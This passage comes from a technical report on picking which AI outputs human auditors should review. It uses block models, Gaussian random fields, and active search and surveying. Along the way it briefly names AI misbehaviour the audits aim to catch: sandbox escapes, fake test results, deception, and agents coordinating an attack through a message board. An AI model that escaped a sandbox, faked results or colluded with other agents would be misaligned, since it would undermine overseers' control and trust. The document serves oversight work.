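| Outputs sharing A's label, including A | MI of A and C (bits) | AA of A and C | Average mistakes after reading A or C |
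|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.64 | 0.5 or 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.47 and 0 | 10.5 and 9.2 | 0.5 or 1 |
| 100 | 0.47 and 0 | 100.5 and 83 | 0.5 or 10 |

In all three rows, average agreement favours the review that leaves fewer mistakes. It would also favour the group of 100 over the pair, so an auditor who wants to label the whole corpus, or estimate how much of it is unsafe, has good reason to consider it.

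### The karate club and the novel

Moore and colleagues tested both scores on three networks whose labels they already knew, revealing each node's label only when the method selected that node. After each review, they calculated the share of unreviewed nodes that the sampler labelled correctly with high probability.

The first network linked friends in a karate club of 34 members, which had split into two factions, one around the instructor and one around the president. *Active Learning for Hidden Attributes in Networks* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper on the method, reports that choosing reviews by either score gave correct labels for about 80% of the remaining members after four or five reviews, with a probability of at least 0.9. With average agreement, accuracy was close to 100% after nine reviews.

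Both scores selected the instructor and the president first, because these two members' labels were uncertain and most other members' labels depended on them. The scores then selected members on the boundary between the factions, and finally those deep inside one faction, whose labels were already obvious. Nobody had programmed this order. It is also sensible for an audit, where reviewers would read a typical output from each group and then the borderline cases.

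One member had closer ties to the president's faction but joined the instructor's, because he was weeks away from a black-belt test and would otherwise have had to start again as a white belt. No method could have predicted his choice from friendships alone. An AI output can likewise be unsafe for a reason that its edges don't reflect, and the auditor will then label it correctly only by reading it.

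The second network contained 112 common nouns and adjectives from *David Copperfield*, with an edge from each word to any word that followed it in the text. It was strongly disassortative, with 1,123 of the 1,494 edges running from an adjective to a noun. Most words were easy to classify once the sampler had found this pattern, so the reviews went to difficult cases such as "early", "low" and "nothing", which appeared about equally often before and after other words. Accuracy reached 80% after 20 reviews and was close to 100% after 65. Mutual information outperformed average agreement in the early stages.

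Choosing the words with the most edges was more accurate than either score at first, but its accuracy soon stopped improving and both scores overtook it. In the karate club network, both scores consistently beat the simpler rules, including random choice.

### Confident mistakes in the Weddell Sea

The third network was a food web of 488 species in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, with an edge from each prey species to its predators. Moore and colleagues tried to predict each species' feeding type, such as carnivorous or omnivorous, and then its habitat.

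The results were much worse. After half the species had been read, the sampler predicted the correct feeding type for about 75% of the rest with either score. After 300 reviews using average agreement, it was confident about almost every unread species but wrong about many of them, giving the correct type a probability of at least 90% for three quarters and less than 10% for the remaining quarter. Accuracy wasn't high for all the unread species until only about 60 were left. Random choice did surprisingly well early on, but both scores had overtaken it by the halfway point.

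Habitats were even harder to predict. To find out why, Moore and colleagues had the block model predict each species' habitat given the correct habitats of all the others. It still mislabelled 219 of the 488 species, with confidence above 0.9 in 94% of those mistakes. More reviews couldn't have fixed this, since the model already had every label except the one it was predicting. The main problem was the benthic group, the species that live on the sea floor. They feed in many different ways and at different levels of the food chain, so they don't connect to the rest of the food web in one characteristic way.

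Next, Moore and colleagues changed the data to fit the model. They replaced each habitat with the model's most likely prediction and repeated this six times, until every habitat matched its prediction. Yan and colleagues report that the changes affected 260 species, more than half. On the altered data, both scores led to almost perfect predictions after reviews of just 18% of the species, or about 88. The main fault was therefore in the model, and the selection rules worked well once the model was right. But this was the easiest test possible, because the labels came from the model itself, and it doesn't show how well the rules would work if the model were only slightly wrong.

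A wrong model also leads to bad choices of which outputs to review. If the sampler gives an output a 95% chance of being safe, the entropy of its label is 0.29 bits, so its mutual information is at most 0.29 bits. The output then has a low priority for review even if the 95% is badly wrong. An auditor would reach the model's most confident mistakes only late in the audit, and with 300 reviews for 100,000 outputs would probably never reach them. Reviewing some outputs at random would expose these mistakes if they were common.

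Fuchsgruber and colleagues later found that the method's performance similarly depended on the model. On simulated 100-node graphs whose true model they knew, choosing nodes by the reducible part of the uncertainty clearly beat choosing at random. It did worse when they left the missing edges out of the model. On five real networks of scientific papers and products, none of the existing uncertainty estimates they tested consistently beat random selection. Their own approximation did better than those estimates on all five, so the idea can help on real data, but an off-the-shelf version may not save an auditor any reviews.

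Yan and colleagues found that the orders in which the method chose species from the food web for the habitat and feeding tasks had a correlation of 0.55, although the two sets of labels were only weakly related. They attribute most of this correlation to the shape of the network. An auditor who searches one graph for deception and then for attempts to escape a sandbox might similarly read many of the same outputs both times.

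### Unsafe outputs that don't resemble one another

The block model's main advantage for an audit is that it can learn patterns like the one in the word network. Unsafe outputs can differ greatly from one another but connect to safe outputs in a characteristic way. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, some agents organised others through the message board. If edges run from the writer of each message to its readers, organisers might have few edges to one another but many to ordinary agents. After a few reviews, the model could use that pattern to find other organisers, even if their transcripts had little in common.

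A text-similarity graph gives the model less chance to do this, since its edges only join outputs with similar text. The model could still help where a harmful answer closely resembles many safe ones. If two users make almost the same request and the system refuses only one of them, a safe output and an unsafe one might have similar embeddings. A method that assumes neighbours share a label would then make errors, while a block model could learn that such edges often join outputs with different labels.

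### Rare misbehaviour needs a different prior

Treating all labellings as equally likely is a poor choice for an audit because it amounts to tossing a fair coin for every output. For a corpus of 100,000, the expected number of unsafe outputs is 50,000, with a standard deviation of only 158, and the prior probability of a 1% misbehaviour rate is around 2^−92,000. In the four-output example, after a safe verdict on output 1, the model gave outputs 3 and 4 a 69% chance of being unsafe simply because they had no edges to output 1. If each output instead starts with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, that 69% falls to 0.8%.

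Riolo, Cantwell and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient method for estimating the number of communities in a network*, discuss the same problem for any number of groups. When all labellings are equally likely, the groups will almost always be close to equal in size, which is unlike most real networks. A common alternative is to make every combination of group sizes equally likely, then every labelling with those sizes. For two groups, a labelling with m unsafe outputs out of n has the prior probability

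P(t) = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, m)].

This prior still has an average misbehaviour rate of 50%, but evidence shifts that rate quickly. Ignoring the graph, 300 random reviews with no unsafe outputs would lower the expected rate among unreviewed outputs to 1/302, or about 0.3%. An auditor who already expects misbehaviour to be rare can use a prior that favours small unsafe groups. *Uncertainty quantification and testing in a stochastic block model* (2021), which studies two groups of unequal size, uses priors of this general kind, which set a distribution for the size of the smaller group and then give equal probability to all labellings with that size.

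### Two labels may need more than two groups

Changing the prior isn't enough if the graph contains many separate clusters. The earlier corpus has 1,000 templates, 10 of them wholly unsafe, with edges only within templates. A two-group model fits this graph best when it divides the templates equally, because this leaves the fewest missing edges within groups. A 500–500 split fits the graph better than the true 10–990 split by about 4.5 million bits. A prior that gives each output a 1% chance of being unsafe favours the true split by only about 325,000 bits.

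Even with that prior, the most probable labelling marks about 480 of the 1,000 templates as unsafe. If the auditor then read one output from each of 300 templates and found three unsafe outputs, the model would still predict that about two thirds of the unread templates were unsafe, when the true figure is 1%. Real similarity graphs have some edges between clusters, but a corpus that covers many topics could easily cause the same problem.

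The remedy is to let each label cover several groups. *Active Discovery of Network Roles for Predicting the Classes of Network Nodes* (Peel, 2013) separates a node's label from its role, which is how the node connects to other nodes. The method learns the roles from the graph and uses the reviewed labels to infer which roles go with which label. The model could then label both fake test results and sandbox escapes as unsafe while treating them as separate clusters.

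Peel tested this on the same three networks, allowing twice as many roles as labels. On the word network, Peel's method reached close to 100% accuracy after about 20 reviews, while Moore and colleagues' method needed 65. It also did better on both food-web tasks and predicted the varied benthic species more accurately. In the template corpus, a model with 1,000 groups would treat each template separately. The auditor would learn nothing about other templates from a safe verdict, but the model would avoid labelling hundreds of safe templates unsafe.

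### Outputs with unusually many neighbours

In the basic block model, all nodes in a group have the same expected degree (number of edges), but real networks usually have a few nodes with very many edges. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, found that the basic model tends to separate high-degree nodes from low-degree ones instead of finding the groups that interest researchers. When it split a network of 1,222 political blogs into two groups, their match with the blogs' liberal or conservative labels scored 0.0001, where 1 is a perfect match.

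Their degree-corrected model gives each node i its own parameter θ_i, and the expected number of edges between nodes i and j becomes

θ_i θ_j ω_ab,

where a and b are the groups of the two nodes and ω_ab measures how strongly those groups connect. The model no longer needs the groups to explain why some nodes have many edges. On the political blogs, its score rose to 0.72. The same problem could affect an audit because a short, generic refusal might be one of the ten nearest neighbours of hundreds of other outputs. The basic model might put all such outputs in one group, whatever their labels.

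Degree correction discards useful information if degree is itself a sign of misbehaviour. An agent that organises hundreds of others will have an unusually high degree, but a degree-corrected model doesn't use that as evidence. The auditor could fit the model with and without the correction and check which version better predicts the labels of some randomly chosen outputs.

Reviews can also help the basic model find the right groups. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, show that the model can divide the karate club well either by faction or into leaders and followers. The leader–follower division fits the graph better, but it puts the instructor and the president in the same group, so it no longer fits the labels once reviews show that they belong to different factions. Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014), in *Phase transitions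 in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, found a similar change on the political blogs. The basic model often divided the blogs by degree when few labels were known, but switched to the political division once enough were known.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Moore and colleagues fix each label permanently after one review, which is risky when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches 90% of the outputs that a careful panel would call unsafe, but also flags 5% of the safe ones. If an output had a 1% chance of being unsafe before the review, a single unsafe verdict should raise that chance only to about 15%. Fixing the label at unsafe would also raise the estimated chance that neighbouring outputs are unsafe by too much.

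The auditor can instead treat the verdict as evidence, multiplying the odds by 18 (0.90/0.05) without fixing the label. *Almost exact recovery in noisy semi-supervised learning* (Avrachenkov and Dreveton, 2020) derives the most probable labelling for a degree-corrected block model with noisy labels of this sort, and reports promising results even when the labels are very noisy. An output with many high-probability neighbours might also deserve a second reading before the auditor relies on its label.

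### Making the calculation fast enough

Gibbs sampling is slow. For each review in the food web, Moore and colleagues ran the sampler from 100 random starts for 50,000 steps each, or about 10,000 steps per species. At the same rate, a corpus of 100,000 outputs would need about a billion steps per review and 300 billion for 300 reviews. Larger graphs might also need more steps per output. Yan and colleagues describe a random graph with half of all possible edges, on which the time the sampler needs to move between two equally good sets of labellings grows exponentially with the square of the number of nodes. Peel didn't run the method on a network of 2,708 scientific papers because it doesn't scale well to that size.

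Reviewing outputs in batches would require fewer calculations, but the highest-scoring outputs often provide the same information. In the three-output example, a batch of two would contain A and B, and the second review would be wasted. The auditor could reduce this problem by choosing one output, assuming its most likely label, and recalculating before choosing the next.

A faster way to estimate label probabilities is belief propagation, which Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, developed for block models. Each edge carries two messages, one in each direction. The message from output i to output j contains the probability of each label for i, calculated as if j were not in the graph:

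m(i→j, a) ∝ q_a e^(−h_a) ∏ [Σ_b c_ab m(l→i, b)].

The product covers all of i's neighbours l except j. Here q_a is the expected share of outputs with label a, c_ab is the edge probability multiplied by the number of outputs, and h_a accounts for all the missing edges together. The program updates the messages until they stop changing, then combines the messages arriving at each output to get its label probabilities. Zhang and colleagues add reviews by fixing the messages from each reviewed output at its known label.

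A corpus of 100,000 outputs with ten nearest neighbours each has between one and two million messages to update in each round. This is far less work than a billion sampling steps, and the program computes the probabilities directly instead of averaging many samples.

These probabilities give the entropy of each label, but not its mutual information with the others. Zhang and colleagues suggested estimating mutual information with belief propagation, but left this for future work. It could be done by running belief propagation twice for each candidate, once with its label fixed at safe and once at unsafe, and measuring how much the other outputs' probabilities change. Summing the expected fall in entropy over the other outputs would also give candidates in large groups higher scores, which mutual information with the whole set does not.

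Even two runs per candidate would be too many for a whole corpus, so the auditor would need a shortlist. *Query-Limited Community Recovery in Stochastic Block Models* (2026) uses a similar two-stage approach for a different problem, in which each query reveals some of a node's edges rather than its label. It first roughly divides the whole graph into groups, then uses the remaining queries on the nodes whose groups are still uncertain. An auditor could do the same with labels, but a shortlist of uncertain outputs would leave out the model's confident mistakes.

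Belief propagation also assumes that an output's neighbours are independent sources of evidence once its own label is known. This is accurate when the graph has few short loops, but in a nearest-neighbour graph, two neighbours of the same output are often neighbours of each other. The calculation can then count the same evidence several times and produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The auditor could check for this by running the slower Gibbs sampler on a small part of the graph and comparing the results.

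If a pilot has shown that neighbours usually share a label, the auditor may not need a block model. On the network of 2,708 scientific papers, where papers tend to cite others in the same field, Peel's method did worse than two simpler ones that assume linked nodes are alike. Peel recommends against using the more flexible method when it is known beforehand that linked nodes usually share a label.

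## Choosing reviews by smoothness over a similarity graph

If linked outputs usually share a label, the auditor can use a Gaussian random field, which gives every output a continuous score (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe) and makes large differences between linked outputs unlikely. It needs only a weight for each edge, not groups or edge probabilities. Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012), in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*, use this model to choose reviews and prove a minimum level of performance for a simple procedure.

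### A penalty on differences between neighbours

Let y_i be the score of output i and w_ij the weight of the edge between outputs i and j. The probability of a full set of scores is

P(y) ∝ exp(−½ [Σ w_ij (y_i − y_j)² + δ Σ y_i²]),

where the sum with w_ij counts each edge once. A difference of 1 across an edge of weight 0.80 adds 0.80 to the penalty, while the same difference across an edge of weight 0.14 adds only 0.14. The δ term pulls every score slightly towards 0. Without it, adding the same number to every score would leave the probability unchanged, and the scores would have no definite variances until someone had reviewed an output. A pull towards "safe" also suits a corpus in which misbehaviour is rare.

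The graph Laplacian is a matrix that holds the same information. Its diagonal entries are the total weight of each output's edges, and its other entries are −w_ij. Adding δ to the diagonal gives a matrix L for which the expression in square brackets equals yᵀLy. For three outputs in a chain, A–B–C, with edges of weight 1 and δ = 0.5,

L = [1.5, −1, 0; −1, 2.5, −1; 0, −1, 1.5],

with semicolons between the rows.

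Once reviewers have labelled some outputs, the model's best prediction for each unread output is

f_i = Σ w_ij f_j / (d_i + δ),

where d_i is the total weight of output i's edges and f_j is the label of a reviewed neighbour or the prediction for an unread one. When δ is 0, each prediction is the weighted average of its neighbours' values, which mathematicians call a harmonic function. If a reviewer finds B unsafe, the predictions for A and C are both 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the reviewer finds A unsafe instead, the predictions are 0.55 for B and 0.36 for C.

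A random walk that starts at an unread output gives the same predictions. At each unread output i, the walk stops with probability δ/(d_i + δ) and otherwise steps to a neighbour, choosing heavier edges more often. The prediction is the probability that the walk reaches an output reviewers found unsafe before it stops or reaches one they found safe. It therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the auditor can read it as a probability.

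### Reviews that reduce the total variance

The model also quantifies the uncertainty of each prediction. Deleting the rows and columns of the reviewed outputs from L and inverting the remaining matrix gives the posterior covariance matrix, Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the unreviewed outputs' scores, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of scores varies together.

The prediction for an output is the mean of its score, so the expected squared error of that prediction is the score's variance. The total expected squared error is therefore the trace of Σ, the sum of its diagonal entries. V-optimality means choosing the reviews that minimize this trace.

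| Review | Variances that remain | Trace of Σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 1.05, B 0.86, C 1.05 | 2.95 |
| B, the middle | A 0.67, C 0.67 | 1.33 |
| A, an end | B 0.55, C 0.91 | 1.45 |

V-optimality selects B, because B's label reduces the uncertainty about both of its neighbours. An auditor who read the output with the highest variance would pick A or C instead.

Trying every possible list of 300 reviews is impossible, so Ma and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which adds the best single review, updates Σ and repeats. Inverting a matrix for each candidate would be slow, but reading output v lowers the trace by

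Σ_u (Σ_uv)² / Σ_vv,

where the sum covers all unread outputs u, including v itself. The program can calculate this from one column of the existing matrix. It can also divide the reduction by the cost of the review, which matters when some transcripts are very long. A one-minute conversation that lowers the trace by 1.5 is then a better choice than a 30-minute transcript that lowers it by 20.

Ma and colleagues prove that the greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with the same budget. The proof relies on submodularity, which means that a review never becomes more useful as other reviews are added to the list. Submodularity doesn't hold for every Gaussian model. If one variable is the sum of two others, learning the sum makes the two parts more informative about each other. A Gaussian random field with non-negative edge weights can't contain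 such a relationship, so correlations between unread outputs never grow as the audit proceeds.

The guarantee applies to the reduction in uncertainty, not to the remaining uncertainty. If the total variance starts at 1,000 and the best list would bring it down to 100, the greedy list could leave as much as 431. The guarantee also doesn't cover real mistakes if the graph predicts the labels poorly.

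Ma and colleagues tried to predict each person's field in a network of 1,711 computer scientists linked by joint papers. Over 120 repetitions, V-optimality did better than both random choice and a mutual-information rule. The mutual-information rule used a Gaussian model, so the result doesn't show that V-optimality beats mutual information in a block model.

### How the pull towards zero changes the order

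Unlike mutual information, V-optimality can account for how many outputs share a label, but whether it does depends on δ. Suppose a corpus contains a linked pair and a separate group of 100 outputs, all linked to one another, and every edge weight is 1. If δ is 0.5 for every output, reading one of the pair lowers the trace by 1.73, but reading one of the 100 lowers it by only 1.34. Each of the 100 outputs has its own pull towards zero, and the combined effect is that the model treats the whole group as almost certainly safe before anyone has read any of it.

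The model also allows a different δ for each output. If the auditor lowers δ to 0.01 in the large group, the total pull on the group equals that on the pair. Reading one of the group's 100 outputs then lowers the trace by 99. An auditor who sets one δ for the whole corpus without checking its effect could easily leave the largest groups until last.

### A list that ignores the verdicts

Σ depends on which outputs reviewers have read, but not on what they found. In the three-output chain, A and C each have a variance of 0.67 after a review of B, whether B was safe or unsafe. The verdict changes the predictions but not the next choice, so the auditor can choose the whole review list before anyone reads an output, as long as nobody uses the verdicts to adjust the edge weights or δ.

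This is convenient because any number of reviewers can work at the same time, and a company can't influence which outputs they read by disputing the early verdicts. But an audit that finds 20 unsafe outputs in its first 50 reviews will continue with the same list as one that finds none. If reviewers find a sandbox escape, they won't read its neighbours unless those were already on the list.

*Dirichlet Active Learning* (Miller and Murray, 2023) traces the problem to the Gaussian model, which suits continuous measurements better than categories. When a label is either 0 or 1, its variance depends on the prediction. The variance is 0.25 when the chance of being unsafe is 50%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The Gaussian variance can be the same in both cases.

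### Following the verdicts

Expected error minimisation does use the labels. For each unread output, the program assumes a safe verdict, predicts the labels of the other unread outputs and adds up the expected mistakes. It repeats this for an unsafe verdict, then averages the two totals, weighted by the probability of each verdict. The reviewer reads the output with the lowest average. In 2003 Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani applied this method to harmonic predictions, which they treated as probabilities.

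*Graph-Based Active Learning* (Jun and Nowak, 2016) uses a chain of 18 nodes, which we can treat as outputs, to show what can go wrong. Outputs 10, 11 and 12 are unsafe and the rest are safe. The auditor already knows the labels of outputs 1 and 11 and can review four more.

| Method | Outputs read | Mistakes among all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |
| A fixed-list method closely related to V-optimality | 3, 6, 13, 16 | 1 |
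| Expected error minimisation with exact probabilities | 6, 8, 13, 16 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues' method uses all four reviews to find the boundary between outputs 1 and 11. It never selects an output beyond 11, because the harmonic prediction for outputs 12 to 18 is "unsafe" with complete certainty. The fixed list covers the whole chain but wastes a review on output 3, which lies between two outputs that turn out to be safe.

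An exact calculation with two-valued labels gives output 12 an 88% chance of being unsafe, falling to 57% for output 18. These probabilities are too slow to compute on large graphs, so Jun and Nowak approximate them by

P(unsafe) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−2h/Σ_ii)),

where h is the harmonic prediction on a scale from −1 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Dividing by the variance brings the probability closer to 50% for outputs far from any review. On the chain, this approximation leads to the same four reviews as the exact calculation.

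The difference would be greatest at the start of an audit. Until a reviewer finds something unsafe, the harmonic prediction for every output is "safe", so the expected error is zero everywhere and Zhu and colleagues' method chooses at random. Jun and Nowak saw this on a 10-by-10 grid with two small patches of positive nodes. Zhu and colleagues' method did badly in the first half, partly because it traced the edge of one patch while missing the other, but it finished with the highest accuracy. On three real networks, Jun and Nowak's own method matched the fixed-list method early on and later did at least as well as Zhu and colleagues' method.

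### Counting nearby reviews as partial evidence

Miller and Murray replace the Gaussian scores with running counts of safe and unsafe evidence. A verdict adds 1 to the reviewed output's count and a fraction to the counts of other outputs, depending on how well the graph connects them to the reviewed one. To find these fractions, the program solves (L₀ + τI)g = e, where L₀ is the Laplacian without δ, τ is a small positive number, and e is 1 at the reviewed output and 0 elsewhere. It then rescales g to run from 0 to 1. On the three-output chain with τ = 0.5, a verdict on A counts as 0.29 of a verdict on B and adds nothing for C.

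Let a and b be an output's safe and unsafe counts, including a starting amount for each, and let n = a + b. The estimated chance that the output is unsafe is b/n. The score for choosing reviews, called the Dirichlet variance, is

2ab / (n²(n + 1)).

This score distinguishes an output with no evidence from one with conflicting evidence, even if both have a 50% chance of being unsafe. Miller and Murray give every label the same starting count. An auditor who expects 1% of outputs to be unsafe could use unequal starting counts, which would change the review order.

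| Evidence from nearby reviews | Score, starting counts 1 and 1 | Score, starting counts 0.99 safe and 0.01 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.010 |
| 3 safe | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 safe and 1.5 unsafe | 0.083 | 0.094 |

With equal starting counts, the auditor explores unread parts of the graph first. With the more realistic counts, the auditor goes straight to any area where reviewers have found both safe and unsafe outputs. This helps find more examples of a known fault, but it could delay the discovery of new faults.

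Miller and Murray prove that, under certain assumptions about the clusters and how evidence spreads, K reviews are enough to reach K clusters. Their score also takes little compute, because the work per output depends only on the number of labels, whereas V-optimality compares each candidate with the whole corpus. They also test a version that draws the next output at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes this almost the same as simple random sampling, and a large one almost always picks the output with the highest score. Random selection also lets the auditor later correct an estimated misbehaviour rate for the way the outputs were chosen, provided the selection probabilities are recorded.

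### Exploring first

Another option is to split the budget into two stages. Hardiman-Mostow, Mauro and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs*, first choose outputs that represent the graph's clusters, then switch to those whose predicted label is least certain. They use the graph's curvature, which reflects its cluster structure, to choose the early reviews and decide when to switch. This method consistently beat earlier graph-based methods on standard image-classification tasks with few labels.

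They also point out that V-optimality is limited in practice because the program must store the whole matrix Σ. For 100,000 outputs, this is ten billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes. Their method needs less memory because it works from the graph itself, where most pairs of outputs have no edge. If several reviewers work at once, a rule from earlier work prevents duplication by accepting an output into a batch only if it scores higher than all its neighbours.

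In *An Approximation Algorithm for Graph Label Selection*, John, Meierhans and Probst Gutenberg (2026) focus on the worst gap in coverage instead of the average uncertainty. For every possible cluster of unread outputs, they divide the total weight of the edges leaving the cluster by the number of outputs in it. A low value means the cluster is weakly linked to other outputs for its size, so reviews elsewhere provide little evidence about it. They aim to choose reviews that make the lowest value as high as possible.

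Choosing one output at a time can fail badly here. Take a star graph in which one central output is linked to four others, with a budget of four reviews. It is best to review the four outer outputs, because the unreviewed centre then has four links to reviewed outputs. But the centre looks like the best first choice, and reviewing it leaves out an outer output that has only one link. John and colleagues choose the whole list at once and give the first guarantee for this problem that doesn't require extra reviews. This guarantee is much weaker than the 63% for V-optimality, since the possible shortfall grows with the size of the graph.

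Neither approach solves the problem of having more separate clusters than reviews. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 unconnected templates, 300 reviews leave at least 700 templates unread. The worst gap then scores zero whichever templates the auditor picks, and a method that must visit every cluster before it stops exploring would spend all 300 reviews on exploration.

*Higher-Order Regularization Learning on Hypergraphs* (2025) keeps the selection rule but replaces the graph with a hypergraph, in which one edge can join many nodes, such as all the outputs from one environment. Its results over 100 trials of active learning suggest that early reviews are more informative when the model is smoother in dense regions.

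### Graph neural networks and random choice

A graph neural network predicts a node's label from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. For an audit, the features could include an output's embedding, the tools it used and its length. The network learns from the reviewed labels how to combine these features, and the auditor can then use uncertainty sampling to choose the next output to review.

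Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that if the auditor knows the process that generated the data, the best output to review is the one with the most epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more labels could remove. This is hard to estimate with a real neural network. One common method switches off random parts of the network many times and measures how much its predictions vary. On a graph of machine-learning papers, choosing which papers to label this way gave a model an average accuracy of 59.2% over the labelling process, compared with 64.9% for choosing at random.

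This may be partly because most graph neural networks pass information only along existing edges, so they don't use the missing edges that helped in Fuchsgruber and colleagues' simulations.

Of the older strategies tested, only a form of expected error minimisation consistently beat random choice. On the same network of papers, it averaged 71.4%, compared with 63.9% for random choice with the same classifier. But it must train a new model for every possible label of every unread node, which would be about 200,000 models per review for a corpus of 100,000 outputs.

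Fuchsgruber and colleagues' approximation has the same drawback. It adds one possible label at a time, retrains the network and measures how much more confident the network becomes about the other labels. The approximation beat the best existing uncertainty estimate by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points across the five networks.

*GATTA* (Bánfi, Gézsi and Formanek, 2026) presents a way to improve the estimates that takes less computation. The method makes several altered copies of the graph by hiding features, adding noise or removing edges, then averages the network's uncertainty over the copies. With this change, simple measures such as entropy performed about as well as methods that take more computation, including Fuchsgruber and colleagues' approximation.

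Altering a graph can change a node's correct label, so Bánfi and colleagues can also discard, for each node, the altered copies of the graph in which its predicted label changes. This filter could be a mistake in an audit. If the network predicts that an output is safe but changes its prediction when a few edges are removed, that is a good reason to read the output, and the filter would discard the copies that show the change.

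These benchmarks also differ from an audit. Both studies start with one labelled example of every class and then allow four reviews per class, which would be eight reviews for an auditor with two labels. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may have no unsafe example to start from. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because a model that labelled every output safe would be 99% accurate in a corpus with a 1% misbehaviour rate.

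### When neighbours have different labels

Smoothness can mislead the auditor most about unsafe outputs that closely resemble safe ones. Suppose an unsafe output has ten neighbours, with edges of weight 1, and reviewers have found all ten safe. With δ = 0.5, the Gaussian random field predicts a score of 0 with a variance of 0.095, while an output with no edges has a variance of 2. V-optimality therefore ranks the unsafe output near the bottom for review. Giving negative weights to edges between unlike outputs isn't a simple solution, because the proof of the greedy guarantee requires non-negative weights.

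In *Robust Offline Active Learning on Graphs*, Wu and Yuan (2024) relax the smoothness assumption by using each node's features as well as its edges. Their method starts with patterns that change slowly across the graph, then allows more abrupt differences between neighbours as the budget grows. At the extreme, it uses only the features. An auditor could then separate two similar transcripts if only one contained a suspicious tool call and the features recorded that call.

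Like V-optimality, the method chooses its whole list in advance. To limit the effect of wrong labels, Wu and Yuan draw a small random set of representative candidates at each step and choose the most informative one. The method was competitive with existing ones, especially when the features and labels contained errors.

An auditor could also improve the graph's edges. *Language Models as Messengers* (2025) argues that research on active learning in graphs has concentrated on labels and overlooked unreliable edges. It proves that standard graph neural networks classify poorly when nodes in some classes have far more neighbours of their own class than nodes in others. This is likely in an audit, where almost all of a safe output's neighbours are safe but an unsafe output may have few unsafe neighbours. The paper uses a language model to add information to selected edges, which improves the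 predictions but doesn't choose which outputs to review.

There is still little evidence on how to choose reviews in such graphs. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Vertex Classification Starting from an Unlabeled Dataset* (2025) relies on neighbours being similar and leaves graphs where they are not to future work. It also reports that its model is robust when fewer than 20% of labels are wrong, but an audit can tolerate far fewer wrong labels, because false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when misbehaviour is rare.

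### Choosing between a smooth field and a block model

A Gaussian random field has clear advantages when a pilot shows that unsafe outputs have many unsafe neighbours. It can handle hundreds of separate clusters without the error the two-group block model made in the template example, which was to treat half of them as unsafe. It also uses edge weights directly. Its calculations remain exact when an output's neighbours are linked to one another, which is common in nearest-neighbour graphs and causes problems for belief propagation.

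A block model is better than a smooth field when unsafe outputs connect to the rest of the graph in a distinctive way but not to one another. In the *David Copperfield* network, where most edges joined an adjective to a noun, a smooth field would tend to give each word the wrong label. If one agent organised an attack, a smooth field would also make every ordinary agent that read its messages look more likely to be unsafe.

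Predictions can be unreliable when very few outputs have been reviewed, even if neighbours usually agree. Miller and Murray mention earlier work showing that harmonic predictions degenerate when extremely few nodes have labels. This happens because the random walk takes so long to reach a label. In a well-connected graph of 100,000 outputs with 300 reviews, a walk without δ takes a few hundred steps to reach a reviewed output, and by then where it started hardly affects which one it reaches. If each output has ten edges of weight 1 and δ is 0.5, the walk has about a 5% chance of stopping at each step, and only about 6% of walks reach a reviewed output. Nearly every prediction will then be close to "safe", mainly because the auditor assumed this in choosing δ.

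## Finding unsafe outputs and counting them are different tasks

Mutual information and V-optimality both help an auditor predict the labels of unread outputs. Garnett and colleagues work out which output an auditor should read next if the goal is instead to find unsafe outputs or to count them. They assume the auditor already has a model that gives every unread output a probability of being unsafe.

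### The best next review for each goal

Suppose an auditor doing an active search has one review left. Reading an output with probability p of being unsafe adds p to the expected number of unsafe outputs found, so the auditor should read the output most likely to be unsafe.

In active surveying, the best last review is the one that leaves the smallest expected variance in the auditor's belief about the number of unsafe outputs. When labels are either safe or unsafe, the expected drop in variance is

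p(1 − p) × (N₁ − N₀)²,

where N₁ is the total the auditor would expect after finding this output unsafe and N₀ is the total after finding it safe. The output's own uncertainty matters, but so does how far its label would move the estimate for the whole corpus.

The two goals can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an auditor has one review left. One unread output has a 50% chance of being unsafe, independent of all others. Another 100 come from a single template and are either all safe or all unsafe, with a 1% chance of being unsafe. The auditor should read the isolated output if the goal is to find an unsafe one, since it is much more likely to be unsafe. If the goal is to estimate how many outputs are unsafe, the auditor should read one from the template, because that lowers the variance of the count by 0.0099 × 100², or 99, compared with 0.25 for the isolated output.

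Garnett and colleagues show the difference on 250 random points in a square, where the targets lie near the centre and the four corners. Uncertainty sampling mostly chose points in the corners, where labels were least certain. The surveying rule avoided the corners because labels there reveal little about the rest of the square. The search rule chose points near the targets already found.

### Why planning ahead favours groups

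Both rules are optimal only for the last review, because earlier verdicts also affect what the auditor should read next. In the three-output example, A and B always share a label and are each unsafe with probability 0.1, while C is unsafe with probability 0.5. An auditor with two reviews who always reads the output most likely to be unsafe reads C and then A, finding 0.6 unsafe outputs on average.

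Reading A first is better. If A is unsafe, B must be unsafe too, so the auditor reads B next. If A is safe, the auditor reads C. The expected number of unsafe outputs found is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. More generally, if the pair is unsafe with probability ε and C with probability δ, reading A before C raises the expected number found by ε(1 − δ), so starting with the pair is better unless C is certain to be unsafe.

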